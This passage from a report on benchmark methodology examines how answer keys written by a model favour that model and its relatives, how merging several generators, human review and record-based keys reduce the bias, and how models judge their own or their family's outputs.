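The rival matches the key on 5% of the wrongly keyed questions, which adds half a point to its score. The generator matches it on 80% of them, because it repeats mistakes it made when writing the key, and this adds 8 points.

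| | Rival | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Points from correct keys | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Points from wrong keys | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Score | 72.5% | 80.0% |

Two equally able models are now 7.5 points apart. In general, this false lead equals the share of wrong keys times the difference in how often the two models match them, here 10% of 75 points. A model related to the generator that matched 40% of the wrong keys would score 76%.

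The less accurate model can even get the higher score. The generator is in fact wrong on at least 80% of the wrongly keyed questions, so its real accuracy on the whole test is at most 74%. The rival's real accuracy is 80% if it does as well on those questions as on the rest.

Human review helps most here, because each corrected key reduces both the false lead and the error in the score. Reducing wrong keys from 10% to 2% would cut the lead to 1.5 points. Reviewers with little time should start with questions on which models from other families agree with each other but not with the key. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because comparing models misses mistakes that all of them share.

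### Using several generators

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called Silencer, combines benchmarks from several generators. It has four steps:

1. The generators pool their lists of subjects, and each writes questions from the combined list.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. All the generators answer each question, and the one that wrote it reconsiders the key after reading their answers and reasoning.
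4. The procedure merges the benchmarks, taking more questions from those whose scores agree best with the merged benchmark. It recalculates the weights until they stop changing.

This reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 across three tasks and two ways of generating questions. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Token use rose by about 30%.

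Most of the reduction in self-bias came from merging questions from several generators. In mathematics, the first three steps together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging equal shares lowered it to 0.022, and weighting the shares lowered it further, to 0.014. Dilution could explain much of this, because when five generators contribute equally, each writes only a fifth of the questions. With equal shares, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven.

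The keys improved much less. According to o3-mini, the share of correct keys rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, leaving about as many wrong keys as in the example above. With self-bias near zero, these errors no longer favour the generators, but they can still make the scores wrong.

Using several generators also does little about mistakes they all make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of results, random choice would give agreement a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, which are the ones a tester would naturally choose to write and check the questions.

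*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, based on other research. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes nearly everyone wrong, but the three models are still far from independent. The self-bias formula can't detect mistakes that all the models share, because an answer key containing those mistakes favours none of them.

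### When a model checks its own work

In both NewTerm and OKBench, the model that wrote the questions also checked them. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often ten models agree with their own output. In one test, a model changes a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve it. In another, it gives an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid.

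The 3,951 trials covered 491 concepts, and the results were adjusted so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The average was 0.89 for valid examples, but GPT-5.2 reached only 0.13 on "none of the above". A model's check of its own work can therefore be quite strict or almost useless, depending on what it checks.

High agreement isn't necessarily a good sign either. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after adjustment for the models' scores on a medical exam. In what they call the consistency dilemma, a consistent model is easier to use in an automated process but may be consistently wrong.

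The link is rather fragile. It appears only in comparisons between models, of which there were at most ten. Individual models did not make the most mistakes on the concepts where they agreed with themselves most (p = 0.66). Leaving out one test, in which models judge a correct answer with incomplete reasoning, weakened the link considerably. The study also didn't have models check answer keys. The result is still a reason not to count a generator's approval of its own key as independent evidence that the key is right.

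A model may also have to grade open-ended answers, and recent models still show some favouritism towards answers from their own model family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models as judges, found that most judges favoured answers from their own family more than human annotators and six unrelated judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. Using a program to compare answers with a fixed key removes this bias, but not errors in the key.

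### Keys from records, and rankings without the generator's family

A tester can also take the answer key from a record of something that happened, so that it does not depend on the generating model's knowledge. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents that use online tools. Models from several families proposed tasks, and an agent carried out each one on the real tools while the system recorded every step. Another model then listed the effects that a solution must produce, such as a changed file. A program discarded about a quarter of the tasks because at least one of these effects was missing from the recording.

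Of the 24 models tested, those from families that had written some of the tasks scored on average only 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks than on the rest. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that wrong answer keys are the main source of self-bias. In the human review, annotators judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. The recordings were therefore useful, because grading final answers against those references would have given about one task in five a faulty key.

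Two models were large exceptions to the average. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of the tasks from its own family and 46.4% of the others, and GPT-5.4 mini had a gap of 28.2 points. Kamiński and colleagues therefore recalculated the ranking without each model's own-family tasks. The order hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.997, but GLM-5.1 dropped from second to third.

This check takes almost no work once the results are in, but if the GLM family's tasks were easier for every model, removing them only from GLM-5.1's score would put that model at a disadvantage. It is fairer to compare two models on only the tasks that neither model's family wrote.

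If one model family generates all the questions, the tester can leave that family out of the ranking. Xu and colleagues found some support for this approach. When Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each generated a benchmark in Bemba and graded three weaker open models, all three ranked Gemma first, Mistral second and Qwen third. However, GPT-4.1 showed a particular bias involving Qwen, so leaving out the generator's family does not guarantee a neutral ranking.

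### Do these findings apply to recent concepts?

None of the self-bias experiments used recent concepts, and a concept's date changes some of the ways bias enters a benchmark. A closed-book knowledge test can't fairly include the generator, because its training data already covers the concepts. The test can include an older model from the same family, but that model was trained before the concept appeared, so it can't have learned the same false fact. If the generator puts the wrong interval between two vaccine doses in the answer key, the older model can match the error only by guessing in a similar way. Wrong keys should therefore give related models a much smaller unfair advantage than in mathematics, where those models may make the same reasoning error, though the scores will still be inaccurate.

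A test that supplies the facts and measures skill is closer to the experiments on general tasks. Related models may misread the same passage in the same way. Such a test can also evaluate the model that generated it, as NewTerm did with GPT-4. Drawing answer keys from documents removes errors that come from the generator's memory, but the generator can still misread the documents, as GPT-4 did with NewTerm's definitions.

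The translation results are most relevant to recent events in languages that models write badly. A benchmark of Ethiopian news in Amharic could be worse both because models know less about the events and because they may write more repetitive questions. For news in English, the effect of the generator's style is probably small. Favouritism in grading is more likely to carry over to recent events, since it concerns the style of an answer and not how recent its subject is.

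This would not be hard to test directly. Several generators could write questions from the same recent documents, and people could check and correct the answer keys. Testers could compare each model's relative score on questions from its own family and from the others, once with the original keys and once with the corrected ones. Any advantage a model had on its own family's questions that disappeared with the corrected keys would come from wrong keys, and any that remained would come from the wording or choice of questions.
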